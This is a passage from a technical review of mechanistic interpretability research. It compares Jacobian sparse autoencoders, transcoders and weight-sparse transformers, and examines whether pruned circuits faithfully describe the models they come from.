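For example, suppose an MLP produces a "France" feature when its input contains both "Paris" and "country of". A transcoder might have one latent that is active on this combination and writes "France" to the output. The latent's encoder row is dense, so it doesn't directly identify the input features that activate the latent. A Jacobian SAE could have one latent for each of the three features, with large derivatives from "Paris" and "country of" to "France". But those derivatives would look much the same if the MLP added the two inputs and either one alone had some effect, so they wouldn't show that the combination matters, as the transcoder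 latent would.

The methods also have different weaknesses. A transcoder replaces the MLP and may produce the right output but compute it differently from the MLP. Jacobian SAEs differentiate the real MLP, but the resulting connections vary with the input. By contrast, the direct connections between transcoder latents in different layers are fixed virtual weights.

Farnik and colleagues think the two methods address different questions and that a meaningful quantitative comparison isn't possible yet. A commenter on the post disagreed, since both methods are supposed to find interpretable circuits, and asked to see the circuits side by side. That seems reasonable. One could also compare the methods by giving people the explanations from each and asking them to predict what happens when an input feature disappears.

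Another commenter noted evidence that transcoders work less well on gated MLPs, in which the hidden layer multiplies two functions of the input, and asked whether Jacobian SAEs have the same problem. Most recent language models use gated MLPs, but the Pythia models don't. Farnik and colleagues expect the formula to be easy to adapt. The near-linearity is less certain to carry over, because changing one latent would change both factors of each product.

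### Beyond one MLP

An independent test gave mixed results. In *SCALAR*, Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025) ranked the connections between two autoencoders by importance, removed all but the top $n$, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They repeated this for many values of $n$ and used the area under the resulting curve as the score. A low score means that a few connections are enough to preserve the model's behaviour. Poor reconstruction also raises the score, whereas a count of small derivatives doesn't take it into account.

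They used a tiny model with four layers and 216,000 parameters, trained on Shakespeare. They also tested their own alternative, the Staircase SAE, in which all layers share one dictionary. Each layer can use the latents of all earlier layers plus a new set, so a feature that passes through unchanged can keep the same latent. The table compares the scores with those of ordinary TopK autoencoders.

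| Layer | Jacobian SAEs, across the MLP | Staircase SAEs, across the whole block | The same, per possible connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 602% worse | 7% better | 53% better |
| 1 | 25% better | 65% worse | 73% better |
| 2 | 10% better | 107% worse | 83% better |
| 3 | 14% worse | 126% worse | 89% better |
| All layers | 9% better | 29% worse | 63% better |

Jacobian SAEs helped in the middle layers and hurt in the outer ones. Fillingham and colleagues attribute the poor result in layer 0 to a badly tuned $\lambda$, and the scores in that layer were so low that the result hardly affects the total. The overall improvement of 9% is much less impressive than the drop in large derivatives on Pythia, though results from such a small model may not hold for larger ones.

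Fillingham and colleagues emphasise the last column, but it overstates the benefit of the Staircase design. In layer 3, the autoencoder before the block has four sets of latents and the one after it has five, so there are 20 times as many possible connections as between two ordinary autoencoders. The undivided score was 2.26 times as high, meaning that a person tracing the circuit would need more connections, but dividing it by 20 turns this into an 89% improvement. Across only the MLP and its skip connection, which adds the block's input to its output, Staircase SAEs improved the undivided score by 19% overall. In a blinded comparison on GPT-2 Small, people preferred the ordinary latents 348 times and the Staircase latents 342 times, with no preference in the other 310 cases.

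Extending the Jacobian penalty to more of the model is difficult. A skip connection is manageable. If $h$ is the normalisation before the MLP, the block computes $x+f(h(x))$, and the matrix between the two autoencoders becomes

$$I+W_2\,\mathrm{diag}(\phi')\,W_1\,\mathrm{diag}(h').$$

This requires $h$ to act on each coordinate separately. Standard layer normalisation doesn't, so Fillingham and colleagues fine-tuned their model to use a substitute that does. Jacobian SAEs could not be trained effectively across a full transformer block, which includes attention.

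The Jacobian is much larger for an attention layer than for an MLP, because an output latent can depend on latents at every earlier token. For a text of 1,000 tokens, the MLP's Jacobian has 1,000 blocks of 1,024 derivatives, while the attention layer's has about 500,000.

One also cannot simply chain the connections of successive layers. With ordinary autoencoders, Li predicted how silencing a latent would affect latents two blocks later. Chaining through the middle latents gave an error of 0.884, almost as bad as predicting no change, while differentiating directly through both blocks gave 0.053. The chain loses information that the middle latents leave out, which is in their autoencoder's reconstruction error. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) instead trains the layers in sequence, from the model's output backwards, with each layer's sparse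 features trained to predict those of the next.

Another commenter on Farnik's post asked why the autoencoders' computation should be made sparse instead of the language model's, and suggested pruning weights. Jacobian SAEs are trained to find coordinates in which an existing dense model has few strong connections, and they can fail if no such coordinates exist. Training a language model with exact zeros in its weights avoids that search, but it produces a new model instead of explaining the existing one.

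## Transformers trained with sparse weights and sparse activations

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers from scratch with both sparse weights and sparse activations. They released the work in November 2025 and published it in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference. They also varied the two kinds of sparsity separately and recorded how the size of the models' circuits changed. The earlier experiment on noisy digits had switched each kind of sparsity on and off, but it measured only accuracy.

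The models follow the design of GPT-2. Most have 8 layers, a residual stream with 2,048 channels, and a context of 256 tokens. Their training text is Python code written by two OpenAI language models. It contains 25 billion tokens of fairly typical code and 10 billion tokens of deliberately simple, repetitive code. Some of the smaller experiments used only the simple code.

### A shrinking budget of weights

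In each training step, the AdamW optimiser updates every weight, and the procedure then sets all but the largest entries in each matrix, by absolute value, to zero. Every matrix keeps the same fraction of its entries, and the rule also covers biases and token embeddings. All the weights may be nonzero at the start of training. The number allowed to be nonzero then falls steadily over the first half of training, or the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 remains nonzero.

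Gradients stay dense, so a weight that has been set to zero can become nonzero again, but only if a single update lifts it above the smallest weight that was kept. If that cutoff is 0.05, a weight that gains 0.01 per step never reaches it, because the procedure resets the weight to zero each time. In SWAT, the earlier method for reducing training compute, a dropped weight keeps its value between steps, so it would pass the cutoff after a few steps. Gao and colleagues suspect that their method doesn't explore different patterns of zeros as efficiently as it could.

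They found that sparser models need higher learning rates, so they scaled the rate by $1/\sqrt{L_0}$, where $L_0$ is the current number of nonzero weights. Without this scaling, gradually lowering $L_0$ brought no benefit. They also kept at least four nonzero weights in every neuron and attention channel so that fewer of them would die. This raised the loss, and they aren't sure they would do it again.

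One component stays fully dense: a table that adds a fixed score to every next token depending on the current token. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries, more than the weight budget of some of the models. It does little harm to interpretability because each entry has an obvious meaning, and it means the sparse weights don't have to store which tokens commonly follow which.

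### One activation in four

The models apply AbsTopK wherever a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream, and in between to the queries, keys and values of attention and the neurons of the MLP. It normally keeps a quarter of the entries at each of these places, so a layer that reads from 2,048 channels uses at most 512 of them on any one token. Ranking by absolute value lets a channel use both signs. For example, one channel is positive inside double-quoted strings and negative inside single-quoted ones, and plain TopK would tend to delete the negative values.

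The residual stream has no such limit. Because it is a running sum, it would usually be dense even if every write were sparse. If each write filled a random quarter of the channels, 44% would be nonzero after two writes and 99% after the 16 writes of an 8-layer model. Gao and colleagues report that entries of the stream are rarely exactly zero. They don't explain why they left it unconstrained, but one good reason would be that anything AbsTopK removed from the stream would be lost to all later layers, while anything it removed from one layer's input would be lost only to that layer.

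The zeros also make the residual channels meaningful coordinates, which they aren't in an ordinary transformer. Rotating the stream would make nearly all the zero weights nonzero and change which entries AbsTopK keeps. The sparsity constraints therefore favour features that line up with individual channels. Gao and colleagues used RMSNorm, which only rescales, because standard layer normalisation also subtracts the average, which turns zeros into nonzero values.

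### Sixteen times fewer edges

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple Python tasks to score interpretability, each with two possible next tokens. The tasks include closing a string with the right kind of quote and continuing a variable with `.add` or `+=`, depending on whether it holds a set or a string. For each task, a pruning algorithm looks for the smallest group of nodes that can reach a loss of 0.15 while every other node is frozen at its average activation. That loss corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token.

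A node is one neuron, one attention channel, or a layer's read from or write to one residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. The score is the geometric mean of the edge counts across the 20 tasks, and lower is better. The geometric mean keeps one huge circuit from dominating the score. For circuits with 10 and 1,000 edges, it is 100, while the arithmetic mean is 505.

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model and a dense model with about the same pretraining loss. The sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller, and this held across the range of target losses they tried.

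Part of the difference comes from how the score counts edges. The algorithm removes nodes, then counts every nonzero weight between the remaining nodes as an edge. In a dense model, 20 nodes feeding 20 others count as 400 edges, even if most of those weights hardly matter. The same 40 nodes in a sparse model might have only a handful of edges. Gao and colleagues agree that it would be better to prune edges directly. The factor of 16 therefore doesn't measure how many fewer units the sparse model uses, or whether those units are clearer.

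*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the comparison on simple English stories, counting nodes instead of edges. For two of three tasks, the sparse models again had smaller circuits than the dense one at the same loss. For the third, telling questions from statements, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the reduction was smaller. So the advantage doesn't depend entirely on counting edges. However, Drori also doubts that the pruned circuits match what the whole model does.

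### Capability, width and circuit size

For a fixed total number of parameters, zeroing more of them made models worse at predicting text, as measured by pretraining loss, but shrank their circuits. In Gao and colleagues' chart of this trade-off, the models have between 0.9 and 14.8 million nonzero weights, and the average circuit has very roughly 500 to 4,000 edges. The circuit for closing strings, which they drew in full, has only nine edges.

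Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same improved both its loss and its circuit size. Doubling the width gives each matrix about four times as many entries where nonzero weights can go, though each neuron then has half as many connections on average. The wider model can still represent everything the narrower one can. Each fourfold increase in possible positions adds about two bits of information per nonzero weight.

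Training on more tokens lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger. Gao and colleagues were unable to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. For comparison, GPT-2 Small has over 100 million weights, nearly all nonzero.

Gao and colleagues also tested whether a circuit's nodes could be treated as simply on or off. A small circuit is still hard to explain if its nodes carry information in how strongly they activate, because the explanation then has to account for that strength. They replaced each node's activation with a step function that has only two values and measured how well the circuits still worked. The results were noisy, but the circuits generally worked better after this change in wider models with the same number of nonzero weights, and in models with more nonzero weights at the same width. Reducing the number of nonzero weights therefore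 made circuits smaller but their nodes harder to treat as simply on or off.

### Varying both sparsities

The main evidence on combining sparse weights with sparse activations comes from three sweeps by Gao and colleagues. They varied the number of nonzero weights, the total number of parameters, and the share of active units, one per sweep, while holding the other two constant. For each sweep, they plotted pretraining loss against circuit size.

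Allowing fewer active units improved the trade-off between the two up to a point, then worsened it until other settings were better on both measures. Gao and colleagues don't state where that point lies, but they usually allowed 1 in 4 units to be active. This activation sparsity is mild compared with the weight sparsity, which left as few as 1 in 1,000 weights nonzero.

So some activation sparsity helps a weight-sparse model, at least by this measure. The sweeps didn't measure whether individual units became easier to describe. It is also unclear how much each kind of sparsity contributed to the factor of 16, because Gao and colleagues don't specify whether the dense model in that comparison used AbsTopK. If it didn't, some of the reduction may come from sparse activations.

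Weight sparsity also affects the activations by itself. Since the residual stream has few exact zeros, Gao and colleagues measured its kurtosis, the average fourth power of the values divided by the square of their average square (for values with mean zero). High kurtosis means that most values are small and a few are large. If a fraction $p$ of the entries are $+1$ or $-1$ equally often and the rest are zero, then

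$$\text{kurtosis}=\frac{p}{p^2}=\frac1p ,$$

so 25% active entries give 4 and 1% give 100. In a grid of models with 7.4 million to 1.9 billion total parameters, kurtosis at the end of the network rose as the number of nonzero weights fell or the total number of parameters grew. The chart uses a logarithmic colour scale from 2.25 to 4.25. If the logarithms are natural, that is a kurtosis of roughly 10 to 70, about what one would see with 10% and 1.4% of entries active in the simple example.

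This doesn't necessarily mean the features became more specific. If kurtosis is computed across channels, adding as many silent channels as there are live ones doubles it. Gao and colleagues say their training leaves many neurons dead, and dead neurons could leave some channels nearly silent, especially in the widest models.

### Why sparse weights might permit more active units

Gao and colleagues draw a further conclusion from the sweeps, that sparse weights let a model have more units active at once without those units becoming polysemantic. The toy model of superposition shows how this could work. Storing three features in two dimensions at angles of 120 degrees takes at least five nonzero weights, because at most one of the three directions can lie on an axis. With a budget of three weights, each feature gets a single weight, and one solution is

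$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first two features now share a coordinate with opposite signs, and the third has its own. If the first and third are on together, $W^\top h$ is $(1,-1,1)$ and the ReLU recovers both exactly. In the 120-degree arrangement, both would come out at half strength. The sparse weights confine interference to the first two features, which cancel when both are on, so more combinations of features can be active without interfering.

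This mechanism is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because circuit size and loss don't measure polysemanticity. On harder tasks, Gao and colleagues still found concepts spread over several nodes that also had other functions, though much less than in dense models. They suggest this might disappear in much wider models. Their models have thousands of channels, while large sparse autoencoders have millions of latents.

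### A model with only sparse activations

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, made nearly the opposite choice. They used dense weights and put a TopK step in each MLP of 5-layer models trained on short children's stories. In their main model, at most 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer are active on a token, about 1 in 1,000.

They scored automated descriptions of 100 neurons by how accurately each one predicted whether its neuron was active, so guessing would give 0.5.

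| Model | Neurons per layer | Limit on active neurons | Description score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small dense model | 256 | None | 0.565 |
| Dense model with about the same loss | 1,024 | None | 0.605 |
| Dense model of the same width | 8,192 | None | 0.667 |
| Sparse activations | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |

The last two rows differ only in the TopK step, so the improvement comes from sparsity and not from width. The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons as a dense one to reach about the same loss. Making an already sparse model sparser takes less extra width. According to a formula that Korznikov and colleagues fitted to their 35 models, going from 64 active neurons to 8 leaves the loss unchanged if the layer becomes about 2.3 times as wide.

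They also extracted circuits for 15 additional prompts. For 14 of them, a group of at most 50 neurons kept the model's prediction at 95% or more of its original probability when all other neurons were silenced. The median group had 12 neurons. That number can't be compared directly with hundreds of edges, because each neuron reads from 256 channels and writes to 256, nearly always with nonzero weights, so 12 neurons have about 6,000 weights. A person can name the neurons in such a circuit but can't easily check from the weights why they activate.

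We can't directly compare the two sparsities across these projects, because Gao and colleagues didn't publish automated description scores for their units and Korznikov and colleagues didn't count edges. Training one model with 1 in 1,000 neurons active and 1 in 1,000 weights nonzero would be informative. The sweeps by Gao and colleagues suggest that such a model would predict text badly at a given width, but Korznikov and colleagues limited only the MLP neurons, which may do less harm than limiting every read and write.

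### The cost in compute

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and to run as dense models of comparable capability. Much of this difference comes from hardware. On NVIDIA's H100, the specialized circuits for multiplying dense blocks perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the general-purpose circuits that can handle scattered nonzero weights. Skipping zeros on the general-purpose circuits is therefore faster only if it avoids at least 94% of the operations. In practice, Gao and colleagues found that it was faster only when less than 1% of the weights were nonzero.

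Some of Gao and colleagues' models are that sparse, but other parts of training are dense. Two of the three matrix multiplications for each layer can skip the zero weights. The third, which computes the weight gradients, can't, because the procedure has to update every weight before it can select the largest ones. AdamW also stores running averages for every weight, and when Gao and colleagues pruned these averages, the models trained noticeably worse.

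The gradual schedule also uses a lot of compute. If the share of nonzero weights falls linearly from 100% to almost zero over the first half of training, it averages about 25% over the whole run. Even perfect sparse hardware could then reduce the number of weight multiplications at most about fourfold. This limit may be avoidable, since schedules that lowered the share quickly over the first few steps reached a similar final loss in some experiments.

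Gao and colleagues don't expect better chips to close the gap completely. A chip that handles irregular zeros must be able to route any weight anywhere, and the wiring for this takes up space that a dense chip can use for arithmetic. The speech network on a reconfigurable chip avoided this problem by arranging its zeros to suit the hardware, but that isn't possible when training keeps the largest weights wherever they are. Gao and colleagues conclude that nobody is likely to train a frontier model this way. In a short post, they say they hope instead for a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps at the level of GPT-3.

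### Bridges to a dense model

To study existing dense models, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one and connected the two with "bridges", one before every attention and MLP block. Each bridge has an encoder $f_i$, which maps the dense model's residual activations $h_i^d$ to the sparse model's activations $h_i^s$ using a matrix followed by AbsTopK, and a decoder $g_i$, which is a matrix that maps back. Each bridge is in effect a sparse autoencoder whose latents are the residual channels of another language model.

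The first part of the loss makes each translation accurate:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{NMSE}\big(f_i(h_i^d),\,h_i^s\big)+\mathrm{NMSE}\big(g_i(h_i^s),\,h_i^d\big),$$

where NMSE is the squared error divided by the size of the target. This alone wouldn't ensure that the models compute in similar ways, since the translation could lose exactly the details that later layers need. The second part therefore runs hybrid models. One hybrid uses the dense model up to block $i$, translates its activations, and continues in the sparse model. Another starts in the sparse model and finishes in the dense one. Training penalises any difference between a hybrid's predictions and those of the dense model. The sparse model also keeps its ordinary loss for predicting text.

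The latents of different bridges are connected by the sparse model's own weights, which are mostly zero, unlike the connections between ordinary autoencoders. But these weights describe the dense model only to the extent that the two models compute the same thing. In a pair of 4-layer models, each model has 8 blocks, so there are 256 ways to choose each block from one model or the other, and the loss covers only the hybrids that switch once.

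Gao and colleagues tested the bridges by steering a dense model in two cases. They chose a channel of the sparse model by hand and recorded its activation $a_t$ at each token of a prompt. They also recorded its activation $a'_t$ on a version of the prompt that should have the other answer. They then added

$$s\,(a'_t-a_t)\,r$$

to the dense model's activations at each token, where $r$ is the bridge's row for that channel, rescaled to suit the dense model, and $s$ is a strength between 0 and 1.

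In the first case, the prompt opened a string with a double quote, and the channel indicated the type of quote. Steering the channel towards a single quote steeply raised the dense model's probability of closing the string with one. In the second case, the channel marked lines that begin with words such as "if" or "while" and therefore end in a colon. The prompt ended in "return True", which should be followed by a new line. Steering the channel towards "while True" raised the probability of a colon, but less steeply.

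These tests show that two channels of a sparse model correspond to directions that matter in the dense one, but the dense model may compute those directions with a different circuit. Gao and colleagues also didn't report a comparison with simpler ways to find a direction, such as taking the difference between the dense model's average activations on the two kinds of prompt.

The losses of a sparse and a dense model on individual tokens had a correlation of 0.93, nearly the same as the 0.94 for two dense models with different random seeds. This suggests that sparse and dense models behave alike, but it is weak evidence of similar mechanisms, because some tokens are hard to predict by any method.

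Bridges also don't avoid the compute needed to train the sparse model. Gao and colleagues suggest reducing it by training the sparse model only on a narrow but important kind of text, such as text involving deception or refusals.

### Attempts to make it cheaper

A year later, in a survey from November 2026, Barez and colleagues still listed the compute requirement and the limit of tens of millions of nonzero weights as unsolved. OpenAI has released the weights of the sparse models, including the one behind the results on counting brackets, so others can study them without having to train them. Drori's open code, which includes pruning and bridges, trained about three times faster than OpenAI's in Drori's tests, which helps but is a small gain compared with the 100-fold compute requirement.

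Research on sparse training for efficiency hasn't filled the gap. According to *Memory-Efficient LLM Training with Dynamic Sparsity* (2026), few researchers have applied methods that keep a network sparse throughout training to large language models. *BARTER* (Sui, Mohapatra and colleagues, 2026) avoids special software by physically shrinking the matrices during training and moving capacity between layers. On image classifiers, this made measured parts of training up to 6.29 times faster than methods that keep full-sized matrices and mask out the zeros. But the smaller matrices are themselves dense, so the remaining units don't end up with only a few connections each.

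OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) suggests extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models as one way to avoid the inefficiency of training sparse models from scratch. *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) partly follows this approach by further training an existing model so that each token attends to only a few others. This limits which tokens exchange information, but not the number of weights.

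Gao and colleagues are also interested in combining sparse weights with a mixture of experts. They argue, by analogy with their result on activations, that if sparse weights allow more active units without mixing meanings, then using only some of the weights on each token might allow more nonzero weights. In *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, Schug (2026) shrinks each expert to a single linear neuron, selects a tiny fraction of many such neurons, and reports gains in both compute efficiency and interpretability. However, selecting a few neurons per token is a form of activation sparsity, so this doesn't test whether experts would let a weight-sparse model have more nonzero weights.

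## Circuits and single weights in weight-sparse transformers

Circuits in weight-sparse transformers were about 16 times smaller than in comparable dense models. But a small circuit helps only if a person can understand it and it accurately describes how the model works. Gao and colleagues interpreted three of their circuits by hand and tested them on the model. In a later replication, Jacob Drori found that the same kind of pruning can produce small, readable circuits that misdescribe the model.

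### Learning which nodes to keep

To find the circuit for a task, Gao and colleagues leave the model's weights alone and attach a switch to every node. Let $x_i$ be a node's activation, $\bar x_i$ its average over the pretraining text, and $\tau_i$ a number learned for that node. The pruned model replaces $x_i$ with

$$m_i x_i+(1-m_i)\,\bar x_i,\qquad m_i=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }\tau_i>0\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

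A node that is switched off outputs its average value, so it no longer carries information about the input. Each switch has the same setting for every prompt and token, so the circuit has to work for the whole task, not just one example.

Training adjusts the $\tau_i$ to minimise the task loss plus a penalty on the number of nodes left on. The step from 0 to 1 has no useful slope, so the backward pass uses the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve instead. A search then finds the smallest number of nodes that reaches the target loss of 0.15. The procedure also fits a scale and a shift for the model's final scores, because pruned models are often over- or underconfident. Gao and colleagues are not sure that this adjustment is legitimate.

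The results depend heavily on the settings, so these were tuned separately for each model and task, with 256 pruning runs each time. The learned switches gave much smaller circuits than a simpler method that ranks nodes by a gradient-based estimate of their importance.

### Closing a string

In the string-closing task, the opening parenthesis and quote form a single token, so the prompt contains either `("` or `('`. The circuit works as follows:

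1. The embedding marks the double-quote token in one residual channel and the single-quote token in another.
2. Two neurons in the first MLP layer read these channels. One fires on double quotes and the other on single quotes. Together they write to two more channels. Channel 985 is positive for both kinds of quote, so it detects a quote. Channel 460 is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones, so it records the type.
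3. An attention head in layer 10 uses channel 985 as its key, which determines where the head looks, and channel 460 as its value, which determines what it copies.
4. The query at the last token is a positive constant. The head therefore attends to the opening quote and copies its type to the last position, where the model predicts the matching closing quote.

For example, suppose the attention score is 8 at the opening quote and 0 at each of 20 other tokens. The quote then gets $e^8/(e^8+20)\approx0.993$ of the attention. If channel 460 is +1 at a double quote, −1 at a single quote and 0 elsewhere, the head outputs about +0.99 for a double quote and −0.99 for a single one, whatever the string contains.

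The full circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. On this reading, two edges lead into the neurons, four lead out of them, one leads to the key, one leads to the value, and one leads out of the head. The query is treated as constant, so it needs no edge. To test this simplification, Gao and colleagues fixed the query at a constant over the whole pretraining text. The loss rose by 0.000026 nats per token, compared with 0.000147 when they removed the query. The constant therefore accounts for most, but not all, of the query's effect on the loss.

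The two neurons, the query-key channel and the value channel have 41 edges in total, and the circuit uses nine of them. With only 41 edges to inspect, someone might have found the circuit without knowing the task. The node that carries the quote type to the last position keeps this meaning across the pretraining text, and its activation is near zero outside strings. Gao and colleagues picked this node as a good example, and some of the circuit's other nodes have less clear meanings.

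### Counting brackets

Another task asks whether a list should end with one closing bracket or two. The embedding of an opening bracket writes to three residual channels, and a value channel in layer 2 adds them up. The attention head there has a query near zero, so it attends equally to every token and outputs an average:

$$\text{depth signal}\ \propto\ \frac{\text{number of opening brackets}}{\text{number of tokens}}.$$

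A head in layer 4 uses this signal as its query. It also has an attention sink, a learned option that takes the attention when no token scores highly enough. The head therefore acts as a threshold and promotes two closing brackets only when the signal is strong.

The circuit can be fooled because it divides by the number of tokens. Two opening brackets in 40 tokens give the same signal as one in 20, so Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The whole, unpruned model did, and so did dense models of similar ability. The researchers also got the sparse model to mistake a flat list for a nested one by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before the list.

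These predictions are better evidence than a low loss on the task, because they concern new inputs and, for long lists, the behaviour of the whole model. But this circuit took more manual work to explain than the string circuit. The explanation covers six channels with 283 edges and leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons with another 1,217 edges. Gao and colleagues also removed a layer that seemed only to amplify the depth signal, then rescaled the signal to compensate. As a check, they replaced that layer's contribution with a linear copy of the earlier signal. This raised the loss by 0.0007 nats per token, compared with 0.004 for deleting the contribution, so the layer was mostly but not entirely redundant.

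The third circuit tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the program sets its value, and a later head uses the name to find that place and retrieve the type. This explanation is partial, and the channels involved have 100 edges. Gao and colleagues chose the three circuits because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each.

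### Sufficient, necessary and still possibly wrong

Pruning guarantees that the circuits are sufficient, since it searches for nodes that reach the target loss without the rest of the model. Gao and colleagues also tested whether the circuits are necessary by freezing only each circuit's nodes, and performance dropped severely. This result is more informative than the circuits' sufficiency because the search doesn't optimise for it.

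But neither test compares what a node does inside the circuit with what it does in the whole model. Drori, whose replication also found mostly smaller circuits in sparse models, made that comparison in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*. The circuits looked readable, but several did not match the model they came from.

One of Drori's tests used a nonsense task. Normally, the model reads a sentence such as "when Rita ran" and continues with "she", or with "he" after a male name. Drori changed the right answers to "when" for female names and "is" for male ones. A circuit of about 30 nodes still reached a loss below 0.05, which corresponds to a probability of about 95% for the "right" word. The ordinary task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss. Low loss therefore did not distinguish the real task from the nonsense one, although circuit size gave some indication.

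This is less surprising given how many circuits pruning can choose from. Even a model with 10,000 nodes has about $4\times10^{87}$ different sets of 30 nodes. For almost any simple behaviour, some of these sets may produce it once everything else is frozen, and gradient descent is good at finding them.

Drori also found that parts of a circuit can work differently after pruning. In the whole model, one attention head attends from the last token to the name. In the pruned model, the same head attends equally to all tokens, because pruning removed its queries and keys. The circuit still works because the remaining value nodes respond strongly to names and very weakly to anything else. Someone who studied only the pruned circuit would therefore miss how the whole model finds the name.

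In another circuit, a node is negative for questions and near zero for other sentences, and the circuit uses it to predict whether the sentence ends with a question mark. In the whole model, the same node's activation at the end of a sentence doesn't depend on whether the sentence is a question. In a third example, pruning may only have shifted a node's baseline. The node is positive on male names in the whole model and negative on female names in the pruned one, but in both it is higher for male names.

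### Different circuits from the same model

A circuit can also generalise differently from the model. In one of Drori's tasks, a sentence such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" should continue with a pronoun for the first person, here "him". The two names had opposite genders in all the examples used for pruning, so matching the first name's gender and choosing the opposite of the second name's gender both gave the right answer. If Peter replaces Mia, the first rule still gives "him", but the second wrongly gives "her".

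The whole model was right 89% of the time when the genders differed and 81% when they were the same, so it must mostly use the first rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random seeds and kept the 77 circuits that reached a loss below 0.15. Many of these circuits gave the correct pronoun almost no probability when the genders were the same, as the second rule would. The model might also contain a weak version of that rule, which would fit its lower accuracy on those prompts. But a circuit that contains only the second rule describes the model badly, because the model is usually right on those prompts.

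Both rules give the same answers on the pruning examples, so the problem comes partly from the choice of examples. Adding sentences with two names of the same gender would presumably rule out the bad circuits. For most behaviours, though, nobody knows in advance which alternative rules to exclude.

Comparing the circuits of two models is also difficult if the result depends on the seed. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and weight-sparse transformers to predict the next step of short formal proofs. They compared the ten most connected attention heads in the circuits of a dense model with the ten most connected in those of a model with 75% of its weights set to zero. For prompts that both models solved, about eight of the ten heads were the same (a Jaccard overlap of 0.67).

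However, many heads had equal scores, and the program had broken ties by head number. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.03, or about half a head. Low overlap is expected because head numbers are arbitrary, so two models could use the same mechanism in differently numbered heads. But a measure that ignores head numbers and groups connections by layer and type gave an overlap of only 0.163, compared with 0.155 by chance. Gao and colleagues hope that sparse and dense models share circuit patterns, but this comparison offers little support for that.

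### The normalisation loophole

Drori identified one way pruning can make a circuit look better than it is. The model divides the residual stream by its overall size before the final prediction. Pruning removes most of what nodes write to the stream, so the stream shrinks and the division magnifies whatever remains.

For example, suppose 20 nodes each add 0.5 in the direction that favours the right answer, for a total of 10, and the whole stream has size 50. After normalisation, the signal is $10/50=0.2$. If pruning keeps only two of these nodes, they add 1, and if the stream shrinks to size 2, the normalised signal becomes $1/2=0.5$. The pruned model is therefore more confident than the original, even though it has lost 90% of the unnormalised signal.

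One can close the loophole by recording the original model's divisor on each input and using it in the pruned model. In the example, the signal would then be $1/50=0.02$. When Drori did this, circuits with the same loss became much larger. In the larger of two models, they generalised better to names of the same gender, but in the smaller model they generalised worse. So the loophole is part of why the circuits are so small, but closing it doesn't reliably make them faithful.

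The scale and shift that Gao and colleagues fit to the final scores may have a similar effect, because scaling also lets a weak signal produce a confident prediction. But the normalisation loophole probably has less effect in their experiments, because Gao and colleagues set removed nodes to their average values, which leaves more of the residual stream in place than setting them to zero, as Drori mostly did.

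### Is the pruning or the model at fault?

Gao and colleagues compare freezing nodes at their averages with a stricter test, causal scrubbing. Under causal scrubbing, if an explanation treats two values of a node as equivalent, swapping them must not affect performance. If it treats a node as irrelevant, replacing the node's value with one from a random other input, not just with the average, must not affect performance either. Their circuits don't fully pass causal scrubbing, and in early experiments even the requirement about irrelevant nodes was much harder to satisfy than the test with averages.

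They nevertheless argue that using averages is unlikely to make a model look more interpretable than it is, because putting a model in an unusual state should usually hurt its performance. This is reasonable for nodes chosen at random, but pruning searches for nodes whose removal improves performance, and the nonsense task shows how well such a search can succeed.

Replacing a node's value with its average has an advantage over activation patching, which instead uses the node's value on a paired prompt. In the variable task, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so patching would miss the nodes that copy the name. Gao and colleagues found that patching made good scores easier to get but gave unsatisfying circuits.

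Drori's results concern the pruning method and don't show that sparse training fails, as Drori also concludes. Drori had switched from replacing pruned nodes with their averages to replacing them with zeros because this usually gave smaller circuits at the same loss, but later suspected that averages would have been more faithful. With averages, however, even the pronoun task took about 100 nodes. The main question to recheck is whether weight-sparse models still have smaller circuits with a better pruning method.

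It isn't obvious how to score such a method. Drori ranked nodes by how much the loss rose when each was removed from the whole model, then counted how many of the top 20 were in the circuit. All the circuits examined scored badly. But the missing nodes often had dense activations with no apparent meaning, and may only have kept the rest of the model in its normal range, much like a constant bias.

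### Removing nodes in unfavourable combinations

A commenter on Drori's post who works on a related method suggested testing supposedly irrelevant nodes by removing random or adversarially chosen subsets of them. Suppose one node adds 3 to the score of the right answer and another subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so ordinary pruning can treat both as irrelevant. Removing only one changes the score by 3, so testing different subsets would show that both matter.

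Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, developed this idea into a method for dense models. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices, each of which reads one direction and writes another, and look for the few that matter on a given input. The model's output should stay nearly the same when the others are left on, switched off or partly switched off, in any combination. They search adversarially for the combinations that change the output most.

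One prompt begins "The princess lost", and the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 as the next word. With ordinary pruning, six parts were enough for this prediction, and the probability rose to 0.895. The same six parts also worked when "lady" replaced "princess". But when an adversary chose which of the other parts to switch on, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. Pruning against the adversary kept 150 parts and gave "her" a probability of 0.443 under attack.

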